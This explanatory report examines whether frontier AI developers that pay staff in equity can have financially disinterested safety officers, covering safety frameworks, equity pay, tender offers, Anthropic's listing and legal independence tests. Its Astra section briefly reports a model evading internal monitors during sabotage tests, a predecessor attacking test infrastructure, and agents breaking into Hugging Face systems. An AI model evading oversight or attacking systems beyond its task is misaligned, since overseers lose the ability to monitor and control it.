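# Can an AI company that pays its staff in equity have a financially disinterested safety officer?

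## Who makes the safety decisions and why their pay is in question

Frontier AI developers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before such a company continues training a powerful new model or releases it to customers, someone, usually an employee or executive of the company, has to judge whether the model is too dangerous. Frontier developers pay nearly all their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights whose value follows the value of the company, so a person whose judgement delays a profitable model can lose money as a result.

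"Safety officer" here means the person or small body inside a company that makes or formally recommends its safety decisions, whatever the job title. A financially disinterested safety officer, in the plainest sense, would not personally gain or lose money from those decisions.

### Safety frameworks and threshold calls

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commits to certain steps when a model reaches one. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that version matched capability levels with required protections, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time. Anthropic also promised to appoint a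 Responsible Scaling Officer.

Frameworks of this kind have since gained some legal weight. GovAI describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, and OpenAI now publishes a separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties in California and Europe. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, though the company itself still judges what is acceptable.

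Anthropic has loosened its original promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to meeting the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic does promise a delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. The officer who applies the policy therefore has more to decide than under the 2023 version, which set out a pause if the company failed to meet a stated protection.

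A threshold call is a decision on whether a model has reached a danger level set in the framework, and whether its safeguards allow training or release to continue. OpenAI announced one on 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra was the company's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can either find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

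Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the result was contaminated, so it assembled a set of 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

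OpenAI also concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed requests in a set of tests designed to trick it, against 59 per cent for Sol. In simulated tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task, Sol attacked it 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Two days later OpenAI released the model, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had become harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Benchmark scores can't settle whether better refusals make up for weaker monitoring, so somebody had to weigh the two and judge that the remaining risk was small enough. OpenAI didn't name the person or group who made that decision in either announcement.

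Anthropic has acknowledged how much judgement these decisions involve. In February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns the automation of entry-level AI research (Anthropic, 2026). Crossing it would have required the company to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so the exact answer mattered less. If the obligation had depended entirely on the determination, Anthropic could have avoided the work by interpreting ambiguous evidence in its own favour.

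### Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer

Under its current procedure, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and separate analyses of notably more capable models in between. Its own specialists assess the risks and draft the report, other staff criticise it, and the company usually seeks comments from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then jointly make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans.

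The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps govern Anthropic, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The policy includes no routine step for either body to overturn an ordinary decision, although a board has general powers over management regardless of any safety policy.

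The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, oversees the resources used to carry it out, receives reports of violations, and decides how to interpret unclear passages. The officer and the chief executive also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

Anthropic describes the officer as a designated member of staff, but the governance section of the July 2026 policy does not name the person. In October 2024 the company announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. The policy does not make clear whether Kaplan still holds it. This matters because a founder usually owns a much larger share of a company than an ordinary employee does. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president,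 joined the company to work on the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported to Kaplan, according to Mathews and Goldman (2025) in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*. Their article does not suggest that Karnofsky makes threshold decisions.

Anthropic has a written standard of financial disinterest for outside reviewers, not for its own staff. When the company commissions an outside review of a Risk Report, neither the reviewing organisation, nor the individuals who do the work, nor anyone above them in the organisation's chain of command may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Family relationships, romantic relationships and shared housing with anyone at Anthropic also disqualify them. The company says it wants reviewers with incentives to be candid, and it warns against choosing teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

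The governance section has no matching rule for the officer or the chief executive, who make the decision that the reviewers only comment on. Anthropic may have an internal conflict-of-interest policy that covers them. A full outside review is required in only two cases. The first is when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge the report for themselves. The second is when the trust asks for a review.

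### OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), staff run automated evaluations on each covered model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the report and either determines whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research. If the model needs protections, a Safeguards Report follows. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more testing, or finds the protections inadequate and proposes alternatives.

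The recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

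Several features of the group limit its independence, even apart from pay. The chief executive or the designated person appoints its members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership may renew, and the chair makes any final decisions for the group. OpenAI also expects the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing severe risks. That is sensible for an adviser who wants the company to listen, but it also means the group must consider disruption to the business.

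OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders, and *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a 2025 news report, likewise describes a committee of OpenAI staff. The appendix that sets out the group's rules lists no members. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that the officials who presented the Astra decision to reporters were Amelia Glaese, a vice president who oversees safety work, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Their role in explaining the decision does not show that either belongs to the group or took part in its vote, if it held one.

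The staff who produce the evidence also work within the ordinary management hierarchy. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and spread the work across other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) carried a company statement that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. On either account, the evaluators are employees whose manager is also an employee.

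OpenAI has since added checks at earlier stages. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to use by staff, and from there to release. The company wrote that the review's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board's committee. This is looser than the framework's rule that the SAG reviews each covered deployment, but it covers research stages that the framework often did not.

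At Anthropic, the safety officer shares the decision with the chief executive. At OpenAI, the SAG is the safety officer in the sense used here because it makes formal recommendations, but the chief executive can disregard them. Even if the SAG's members held no shares, someone else would make the final decision, and that person's finances would matter at least as much.

### The financial interest

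A decision to stop may lower the value of the company, and the people who decide own part of it. Suppose an officer holds equity worth $4 million and expects that declaring a threshold crossed will delay a release and take 5 per cent off the company's value. The declaration would cost the officer $200,000 on paper. This can influence even an honest officer, because the evidence on a threshold is often ambiguous, as Anthropic admitted about Opus 4.6, and that is when a person's interest can most easily bias their judgment.

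Pausing work costs money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training on its latest models. The company wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing bill for the monitored activity. By November it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and acknowledged that its requirements slowed releases.

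These episodes also count against the cruder version of the worry, since a company that pays its staff in equity did declare a threshold crossed and stop work. But it did so after a public embarrassment in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Carrying on as before would also have hurt the company. The harder case is one in which nothing has gone wrong in public and only a few insiders have seen the test results.

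Equity can also encourage caution, since a disaster could ruin the company and the value of the officer's shares. But this incentive is limited because the officer can lose no more through equity than those shares are worth. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and most of such a loss would fall on people who own no shares.

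Apart from government, few outside bodies could make a company's safety decisions for it, and how much government should do so is in dispute. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately in 2026. Under it, he wrote, the federal government could halt training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a federal court in Washington of an imminent risk, and any order would lapse after 45 days. He concluded that Anthropic would mostly decide for itself whether to stop, though he grants that it had reason to fear a hostile administration with wide discretion. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state law. If anything like the draft passed, safety decisions would depend a good deal on the personal incentives of a few people inside each company.

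The published frameworks barely address those incentives. Anthropic's governance section lists the officer's duties but does not mention the officer's salary, equity or freedom to sell that equity. OpenAI publishes how long SAG members serve and who appoints them, but no rule on what they may own. These documents show an outsider how a threshold decision moves from the first test to the board, but not how much anyone involved stood to lose by it.

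To appoint a financially disinterested safety officer, a company would have to pay a senior employee without equity, deal with any shares that person already owns, and give them real authority over safety decisions. This could be expensive, because people qualified to judge a frontier model can usually find an employer who will offer them equity. Even an officer with no shares would still draw a salary from the company, report to its chief executive and need a next job, so removing the equity might leave much of the conflict of interest in place.

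## How equity pay works at frontier AI companies

Equity pay usually begins with a grant when an employee joins. The grant vests over several years, most often four, meaning that the employee earns it gradually. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested part. Many companies add a cliff, an opening period in which nothing vests. OpenAI dropped its cliff for new hires in December 2025, so a new member of its safety staff begins to build a stake almost at once.

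How closely that stake follows the company's fortunes, and how easily the holder can get rid of it, depends on the type of equity and whether the shares trade publicly.

### Options and restricted stock units

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. The company normally sets that price at its own estimate of the share's value on the day of the grant, so the employee gains only if the value rises afterwards. If the exercise price is $2.89 and the share price reaches $83, the holder can buy the share and make $80.11 before tax. If the share price falls to $2, the option has no immediate value and the holder leaves it unused.

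A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to deliver a share once stated conditions are met. The holder pays nothing for the share, so an RSU keeps some value for as long as the share does. Private companies often require a listing or sale of the company, as well as a period of employment, before they deliver the shares. They do this because tax falls due when the shares arrive, and staff who can't sell their shares may be unable to pay it.

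Anthropic employees may hold options, RSUs, shares or a mix, depending on role, length of service and the terms of each grant, according to *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a brochure for staff from the wealth adviser Aspiriant. Aspiriant warns that these forms of equity can look similar on paper but differ a good deal in tax and in when the holder can sell.

The equity of early Anthropic staff has risen very steeply in value. The average exercise price of the company's outstanding options was $2.89 in mid-2026. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* lists the prices at which investors and the company's board valued a share over the preceding 18 months, adjusted for a ten-for-one share split in September 2026. The table applies these prices and the listing price to a hypothetical employee with 10,000 vested options at the average exercise price.

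| Date | Occasion | Price per share | Gain on 10,000 options, before tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Funding round | $5.61 | $27,200 |
| September 2025 | Funding round | $14.10 | $112,100 |
| February 2026 | Funding round | $25.91 | $230,200 |
| May 2026 | Funding round | $58.90 | $560,100 |
| 30 September 2026 | Board's estimate | $71.43 | $685,400 |
| November 2026 | Stock market listing | $83.00 | $801,100 |

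The earlier gains are approximate, because investors in private companies usually buy shares with better rights than employees' shares. They were also paper gains, which the employee could turn into cash only when the company arranged a sale.

An option with a very low exercise price behaves almost exactly like a share. If the share price falls 5 per cent from $83, a drop of $4.15, the gain on an option with an exercise price of $2.89 shrinks by 5.2 per cent, while the gain on one with an exercise price of $70 shrinks by nearly a third. Two employees with the same paper gain on their options can therefore lose quite different amounts if bad news lowers the share price.

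RSUs gain value in a similar way. Companies commonly promise a new employee a sum in dollars and convert it into units at the current share price. An employee who received $1 million of RSUs at $14.10 a share in September 2025 would have about 70,900 units, worth about $5.9 million at the listing price. On a four-year schedule with even monthly vesting, roughly $1.7 million of that would have vested after 14 months. By leaving then, the employee would forfeit the other $4.2 million, more than four times the original grant.

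Employees who leave normally keep their vested equity, but options can be expensive to keep. Many private companies give departing employees about 90 days to exercise vested options, while others allow years. The holder of the 10,000 options in the table would need $28,900 to buy the shares and might owe tax on the gain before receiving any cash from it. RSUs require no purchase, but if their second condition is a listing that hasn't happened, a former employee may wait years for the shares, and some grants expire before then.

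### OpenAI's profit participation units

Until October 2025, OpenAI paid its staff in profit participation units (PPUs), a less common form of equity that gave holders a right to a share of the company's future profits. PPUs vested over time, as RSUs do, but holders did not own shares in the company. OpenAI's business was then a subsidiary controlled by a non-profit, and its investors' profits were capped.

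OpenAI had no profits to pay out, so in practice a profit participation unit (PPU) was worth whatever a buyer would pay for it. Investors set that price in periodic sales, and it tracked the company's valuation. An OpenAI employee's pay therefore rose and fell with the company's prospects, much as an Anthropic employee's did, even though the contract described a claim on profits.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that turned its business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 per cent, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The recapitalisation also replaced the old profit interests with ordinary stock and removed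 the limits on profit.

The change from PPUs to stock made a safety officer's financial interest simpler but no smaller. A former PPU holder now owns stock that gains in proportion to the company's value, with no cap. Stock is also easier to sell once a company goes public, which would make it easier to carry out any plan that requires a safety officer to sell.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta also pay much of their senior technical staff in RSUs, but Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have been on the stock market for years. Their RSUs vest in regular instalments, and each instalment becomes shares that the employee can sell at a known price. The main limits on selling are insider trading law and blackout periods, the weeks around financial results when companies forbid staff to trade. An employee at Google DeepMind who wanted to hold no Alphabet stock could sell every instalment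 soon after it vested, but would still hold unvested units, which cannot be sold.

Alphabet and Meta also earn most of their money from advertising, so a delay to one AI model will usually move their shares less than a similar delay would move the shares of a company that sells little besides AI. How much a delay affects a safety officer's finances still depends on the size of their holding.

Google owns a stake in a competitor, Anthropic. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) valued that stake at more than $100 billion at the listing price. A Google safety officer paid in Alphabet stock would therefore gain a little from Anthropic's success as well as from Google's own models.

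### Tender offers

Employees of a private company have no public market for their equity, so companies arrange tender offers in which employees may sell some of it. The company sets the price and decides who may take part and how much each person may sell. Eligible holders then have some weeks to decide, and the buyers pay those who accept.

In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy back shares from current and former employees. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that those with at least two years' service could sell up to 20 per cent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each. Anthropic would buy at the $61.5 billion valuation from its March 2025 funding round and expected to spend several hundred million dollars. Because of the 20 per cent limit, no one could sell a whole stake through the buyback.

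OpenAI's tender offer of October 2025 was far larger, with staff selling about $6.6 billion of equity to outside investors. More than 600 people took part, and they received a little under $11 million each on average. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each and together received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total.

The sale price valued OpenAI at $500 billion. In its recapitalisation later that month, OpenAI valued the foundation's 26 per cent stake at about $130 billion, which implies the same total. The often-cited $852 billion valuation comes from a funding round that closed in March 2026, five months after the sale.

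In April 2026 Anthropic held a tender offer that totaled 179,883,540 shares at $25.9136 each, or about $4.66 billion, according to the prospectus figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Reports have given the valuation as both $350 billion and $380 billion. Both figures reflect the same share price, but the lower one excludes the $30 billion that investors had just put into the company.

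According to Bloomberg's reporting, as summarised in Exame's *Novos milionários* (2026), investors had set aside up to $6 billion for the tender, but some could buy only part of what they had planned because employees were reluctant to sell. The listing price seven months later was more than three times the tender price, which benefited staff who had kept their shares and meant that those who sold gave up roughly $10 billion in total.

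Many Anthropic staff could have sold part of their stake but chose to keep it, which weakens the hope that employees will reduce their own conflicts of interest when given the chance. Some may have been waiting for a higher price, and others may have had tax reasons or planned to give shares to charity. The totals don't show how common each motive was, or whether anyone involved in threshold decisions kept shares.

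But Protos named three of the sellers: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; and her husband, Holden Karnofsky. None of the three is known to have sold all their shares, and selling only some reduces a person's financial interest without removing it.

In June 2026, *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out US$14 billion. The same month, Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reported that OpenAI was planning another tender offer at its $852 billion valuation. In August, OpenAI used its own funds, not money from new investors, to buy about $7 billion of equity from its staff. Anthropic had also bought equity from its staff with its own funds in 2025. A company that can buy equity from thousands of employees could also, at least mechanically, buy out a single safety officer.

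### Anthropic's prospectus and listing

Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must publish a detailed prospectus in a Form S-1. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, was the first public document to give full figures for equity pay at a company that mainly develops frontier models.

Anthropic's outstanding options had an intrinsic value of $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, IBTimes UK reported, citing the filing. Intrinsic value is the estimated value of the shares minus the exercise prices, summed over all options. Vested options accounted for just over half of it, $50.1 billion.

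That sum has since grown. If the June estimate of the share price was about $60, close to what investors had paid in May, there were roughly 1.7 billion options. At the listing price, their intrinsic value would be nearly $140 billion.

Anthropic also reported $23.7 billion of unrecognised RSU expense. Companies record the cost of an RSU over the period in which the employee earns it, so this is mostly the part of existing grants that staff had yet to earn, which would take about 2.1 years on average. The figure values each unit at its price on the day it was granted, and most are now worth more. If the listing had taken place on 30 June, Anthropic would have immediately recorded $2.9 billion of RSU expense for work that staff had already done. Such a charge is consistent with RSUs that vest only after both a listing and a period of service.

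The company kept granting equity as it approached the listing. After 30 June the board approved about 91 million more RSUs, worth $5.8 billion when granted, or about $64 each. At $83 each, they would be worth about $7.6 billion.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, up from about 940 at the end of 2024. Dividing the RSU expense by the September headcount gives about $4.5 million per employee. That is not a reliable measure of typical pay, because the prospectus totals do not show how the awards divide between senior researchers and everyone else. Options are probably even less evenly spread. Their average exercise price is $2.89, about half what investors paid in March 2025, so most of them probably went to people who joined before the company's largest wave of hiring, some of whom may have left since.

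Given these figures, a long-serving employee in a senior safety post probably has a large holding, much of it already vested. The figures do not show what any particular safety officer owns.

Anthropic's founders own even more. According to Mint, each of the seven planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering, worth $250 million at an assumed price of $74 a share. The final offering included 23.65 million shares from existing holders, seven times that number, so all seven founders appear to have sold as planned. At $83 a share, each founder's sale would have raised about $280 million. Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic named Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is one of the seven.

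Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq the next day. The Tech Portal put its value at about $1.1 trillion based on existing shares and about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which includes the shares that options, RSUs and convertible securities would create. The stock opened at $111.50 and closed 17 per cent above the offer price, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. The following Tuesday it opened at $82.91. An employee with 100,000 shares would have gained and then lost about $2.9 million in less than a week, without any news about the safety of a model.

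Staff could not sell most of their shares during that week, because of a lock-up. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* defines a lock-up as an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after a listing, which keeps insiders from flooding the market. Anthropic staggered its release over a year:

- Eligible staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day.
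- They may sell a further 35 per cent from the second trading day after the company publishes its results for 2026.
- The largest release, of up to about 3 billion shares across all holders, follows the results for the first quarter of 2027 and comes no later than 17 May.
- The founders wait for up to 365 days, though they may transfer up to 29 per cent of their covered shares from the first-quarter release.

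Smaller outside shareholders become free to sell on separate dates. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German report for investors, lists four between 15 December and 2 February, which together make up to 1.3 billion shares available for sale. Holders may choose to keep their shares.

Under this schedule, an Anthropic employee who became safety officer on the day of the listing and was willing to sell all their shares could have sold only a tenth of them immediately. Unless Anthropic and its underwriters, the banks that ran the offering, agreed to an exception, the officer would still hold shares well into 2027.

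After the early sales, most Anthropic employees must sell through a 10b5-1 plan, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The plan is a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic extends the wait to 60 days for many employees. Most large technology companies apply such plans mainly to top executives.

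The rule is meant to let managers share sensitive information with staff without creating insider traders. It helps in the case of a safety officer, who can't quickly sell ahead of the news after seeing alarming test results. But an officer who decides to sell will still own the shares for another month or two, and may have to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold in that time.

OpenAI has published no comparable document. It submitted a confidential draft to the US regulator on 22 May 2026 and announced this on 8 June. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, a company may keep its draft private until 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in September that OpenAI would not list in 2026, and The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) described a listing in 2027 as widely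 expected. Until OpenAI publishes its filing, the evidence about its equity pay comes from the company's occasional statements and reporting on its tender offers.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vested equity is supposed to belong to the employee, but until May 2024 OpenAI's contracts left that in doubt. The person who made this public worked on the safety side of the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. OpenAI gave departing staff an exit agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, risked losing all of their vested equity. Kelsey Piper revealed the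 terms in May 2024 in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he expected to lose all his vested equity. He told the New York Times that it was worth about $1.7 million, and he had earlier estimated it at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

The threat rested on the documents of the separate company through which OpenAI held its employees' equity. Under them, employees who left had 60 days to sign a general release of legal claims, and OpenAI could reduce the vested units of anyone who didn't sign to zero. It could also exclude former employees from tender offers. This was nearly as serious, because tender offers were the only practical way to turn PPUs into cash, so former employees could have kept all their units but never been able to sell them.

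Under the agreement, a safety employee who resigned over a dangerous release would have had to choose between warning the public and keeping vested equity that might be most of their savings. The agreement also gave current staff a reason to avoid disputes that might lead them to resign. Nobody has shown that OpenAI ever cancelled anyone's vested units, but such a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out.

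Altman said after the article that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, which he called embarrassing. Piper then reported that his signature was on the holding company's April 2023 documents, which gave OpenAI those powers. On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

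## What counts as financially disinterested

After OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel vested equity, Daniel Kokotajlo could criticise the company in public and keep his equity. He no longer drew a salary from OpenAI or reported to its managers, but he would still gain if it succeeded. Whether someone in his position is financially disinterested depends on the definition, and so does whether an AI company can have a disinterested safety officer.

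Strictly speaking, a safety officer is financially disinterested in a threshold decision if they would end up equally rich whichever way they decided. An officer who would profit from stopping a model is therefore not disinterested, just like one who would profit from releasing it. For example, an Anthropic officer who sold all their Anthropic shares but kept a large holding in OpenAI might profit from stopping an Anthropic model, and would then have a conflict of interest.

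Hardly anyone meets this standard exactly. Even someone whose pension fund tracks the US stock market owns a little of Alphabet and Meta. A usable definition has to settle whose money counts, which kinds of money count, and when an interest is small enough to ignore. For example, if a stop would cut the share price by 5 per cent, a person with $10,000 of stock would lose only $500.

### Four grades

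The possible definitions run from loose to strict. Each grade in this list also includes the requirements of the grades above it.

1. No equity in the company: the officer has no shares, options, RSUs or other rights whose value follows the company's, vested or unvested.
2. No direct or family interest: neither the officer nor a spouse, partner or dependent child has any investment that the decision could affect. This includes stakes in competitors, suppliers and customers.
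3. No income that depends on the company: the officer and their household receive no salary, fees or other payments from the company and are not negotiating for any.
4. No personal stake of any kind: the officer has no career, reputation, friendship or cause that the decision could help or harm.

To keep an officer free of equity, a company only has to write the contract that way and deal with any shares the officer already has. Ruling out direct and family interests is more intrusive, because a spouse may have to disclose or sell investments. No employee can meet the income requirement as listed, because the company pays their salary. Almost nobody qualified to judge a frontier model could claim to have no personal stake, because such people have usually worked in the field and have colleagues and published opinions there.

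The income requirement can also be read more loosely, as covering only income that the decision could change. If a company guaranteed an officer a fixed salary for five years, whether or not it released any model, the officer's pay would come from the company but would hardly vary with a threshold decision. An employee could come close to meeting this looser requirement if the company could not easily dismiss them.

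### Delaware's test for directors

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the directors of such a company to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. A board must weigh all three when it reviews a threshold call.

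Under Section 365(c), a director's ownership of company stock "shall not alone, for the purposes of this section, create a conflict of interest" when the director weighs those aims, unless it would create a conflict at an ordinary company.

Section 144 of the Delaware Code, which covers dealings between a company and its insiders, defines a disinterested director as someone who is not a party to the transaction, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. A material interest is a benefit that could reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity, "other than 1 which would devolve on the corporation or the stockholders generally". A rise in the share price benefits all stockholders, so it normally doesn't count as a material interest, however many shares the director has. A bonus for releasing a model by a certain date could count, because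 it would go to the director alone.

This makes sense if the purpose is to protect stockholders from directors who enrich themselves at the company's expense. A director with a large holding loses money when the other stockholders do, so they have a reason to trust that director with their money. But a threshold decision is meant to protect people who are mostly outside the company. If directors release a dangerous model and the share price rises, they gain along with the other stockholders, while people outside the company bear most of the risk.

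Section 365 covers directors, and a safety officer need not be one. It still matters here because the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, who have the final or joint final say on threshold decisions, are directors of their companies.

Disinterested directors also have legal protection. Under section 365(b), directors satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if a balancing decision is "both informed and disinterested" and is not one that no person of sound judgement would approve. The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this protection in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, a case about MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that helps international students pay for their studies. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations*, the company's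 board approved a deal that raised two lenders' combined stake from 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent, after a disinterested committee evaluated the alternatives. Stockholders objected that the committee should have sought more value for them, but the court ruled against them because they had not alleged enough to overcome the statutory protection.

An Anthropic director with millions of shares could probably claim the same protection whether they approved the release of a borderline model or held it back at the stockholders' expense.

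Members of the public could not challenge either decision under section 365, because it gives directors no duty to them. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, and many long-serving employees probably each own that many. At OpenAI, which is unlisted, 2 per cent would be worth about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation.

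Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) also explains that the law now presumes a listed company's director is disinterested in a transaction if the director is not involved in it and meets the stock exchange's criteria for independence. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can overturn the presumption. Stock exchanges don't treat a company's own executives as independent, so since Anthropic's listing this rule could benefit its outside directors but not its chief executive.

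### The auditor's test

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of outsiders, and investors rely on them to report bad news. Their position is closer to a safety officer's than a director's is, and they must meet a much stricter test of financial independence than directors do.

Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 2-01 (SEC, 2021), an accountant is not independent if they have "a direct financial interest or a material indirect financial interest" in the company they audit. The rule bars direct investments, such as stocks, bonds, notes and options, by the audit firm, the people it covers within the firm, and their immediate families. It sets no minimum amount, so owning a single share breaks it. Someone who unexpectedly inherits shares must get rid of them as soon as practicable, and no later than 30 days after they know about the shares and are free to sell them.

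The rule even bars a covered person from owing more than $10,000 on a credit card issued by a bank that the firm audits, but it allows small stakes in diversified funds that hold the client's shares.

Rule 2-01 also bars an auditor from working for the client, so an in-house safety officer would fail it even without equity. Apart from its specific bans, the rule requires that a reasonable investor who knows all the facts would consider the accountant capable of "exercising objective and impartial judgment". The SEC therefore cares about appearances as well as actual bias. In *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020), it argued that investors who doubt an auditor's independence will have less confidence in the audited accounts.

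Even this test does not ban income from the company, because audit firms earn fees from the clients they audit. SEC staff warn in *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* that when fees go unpaid for a long time and become large compared with the fee for the current audit, the accountant may appear to have "a direct interest in the results of operations of ...". Prompt payment avoids that problem, but the auditor still depends on the client for future work.

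### The federal employee's test

The third legal test is a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). It applies to federal officials who participate "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Advising or recommending counts as participation, so the rule would still apply to an official in the position of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group even if someone else made the final decision.

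The statute also attributes to the official the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an organisation the official works for or helps to run, and anyone the official is negotiating with about a job. If a company applied the same rule to its safety officer, the officer would not count as disinterested, because the company's financial interest would be attributed to them.

A government inspector doesn't have this problem because the inspector works for the government. The statute can require officials to be separate from the businesses they judge, but an in-house officer is by definition part of the company.

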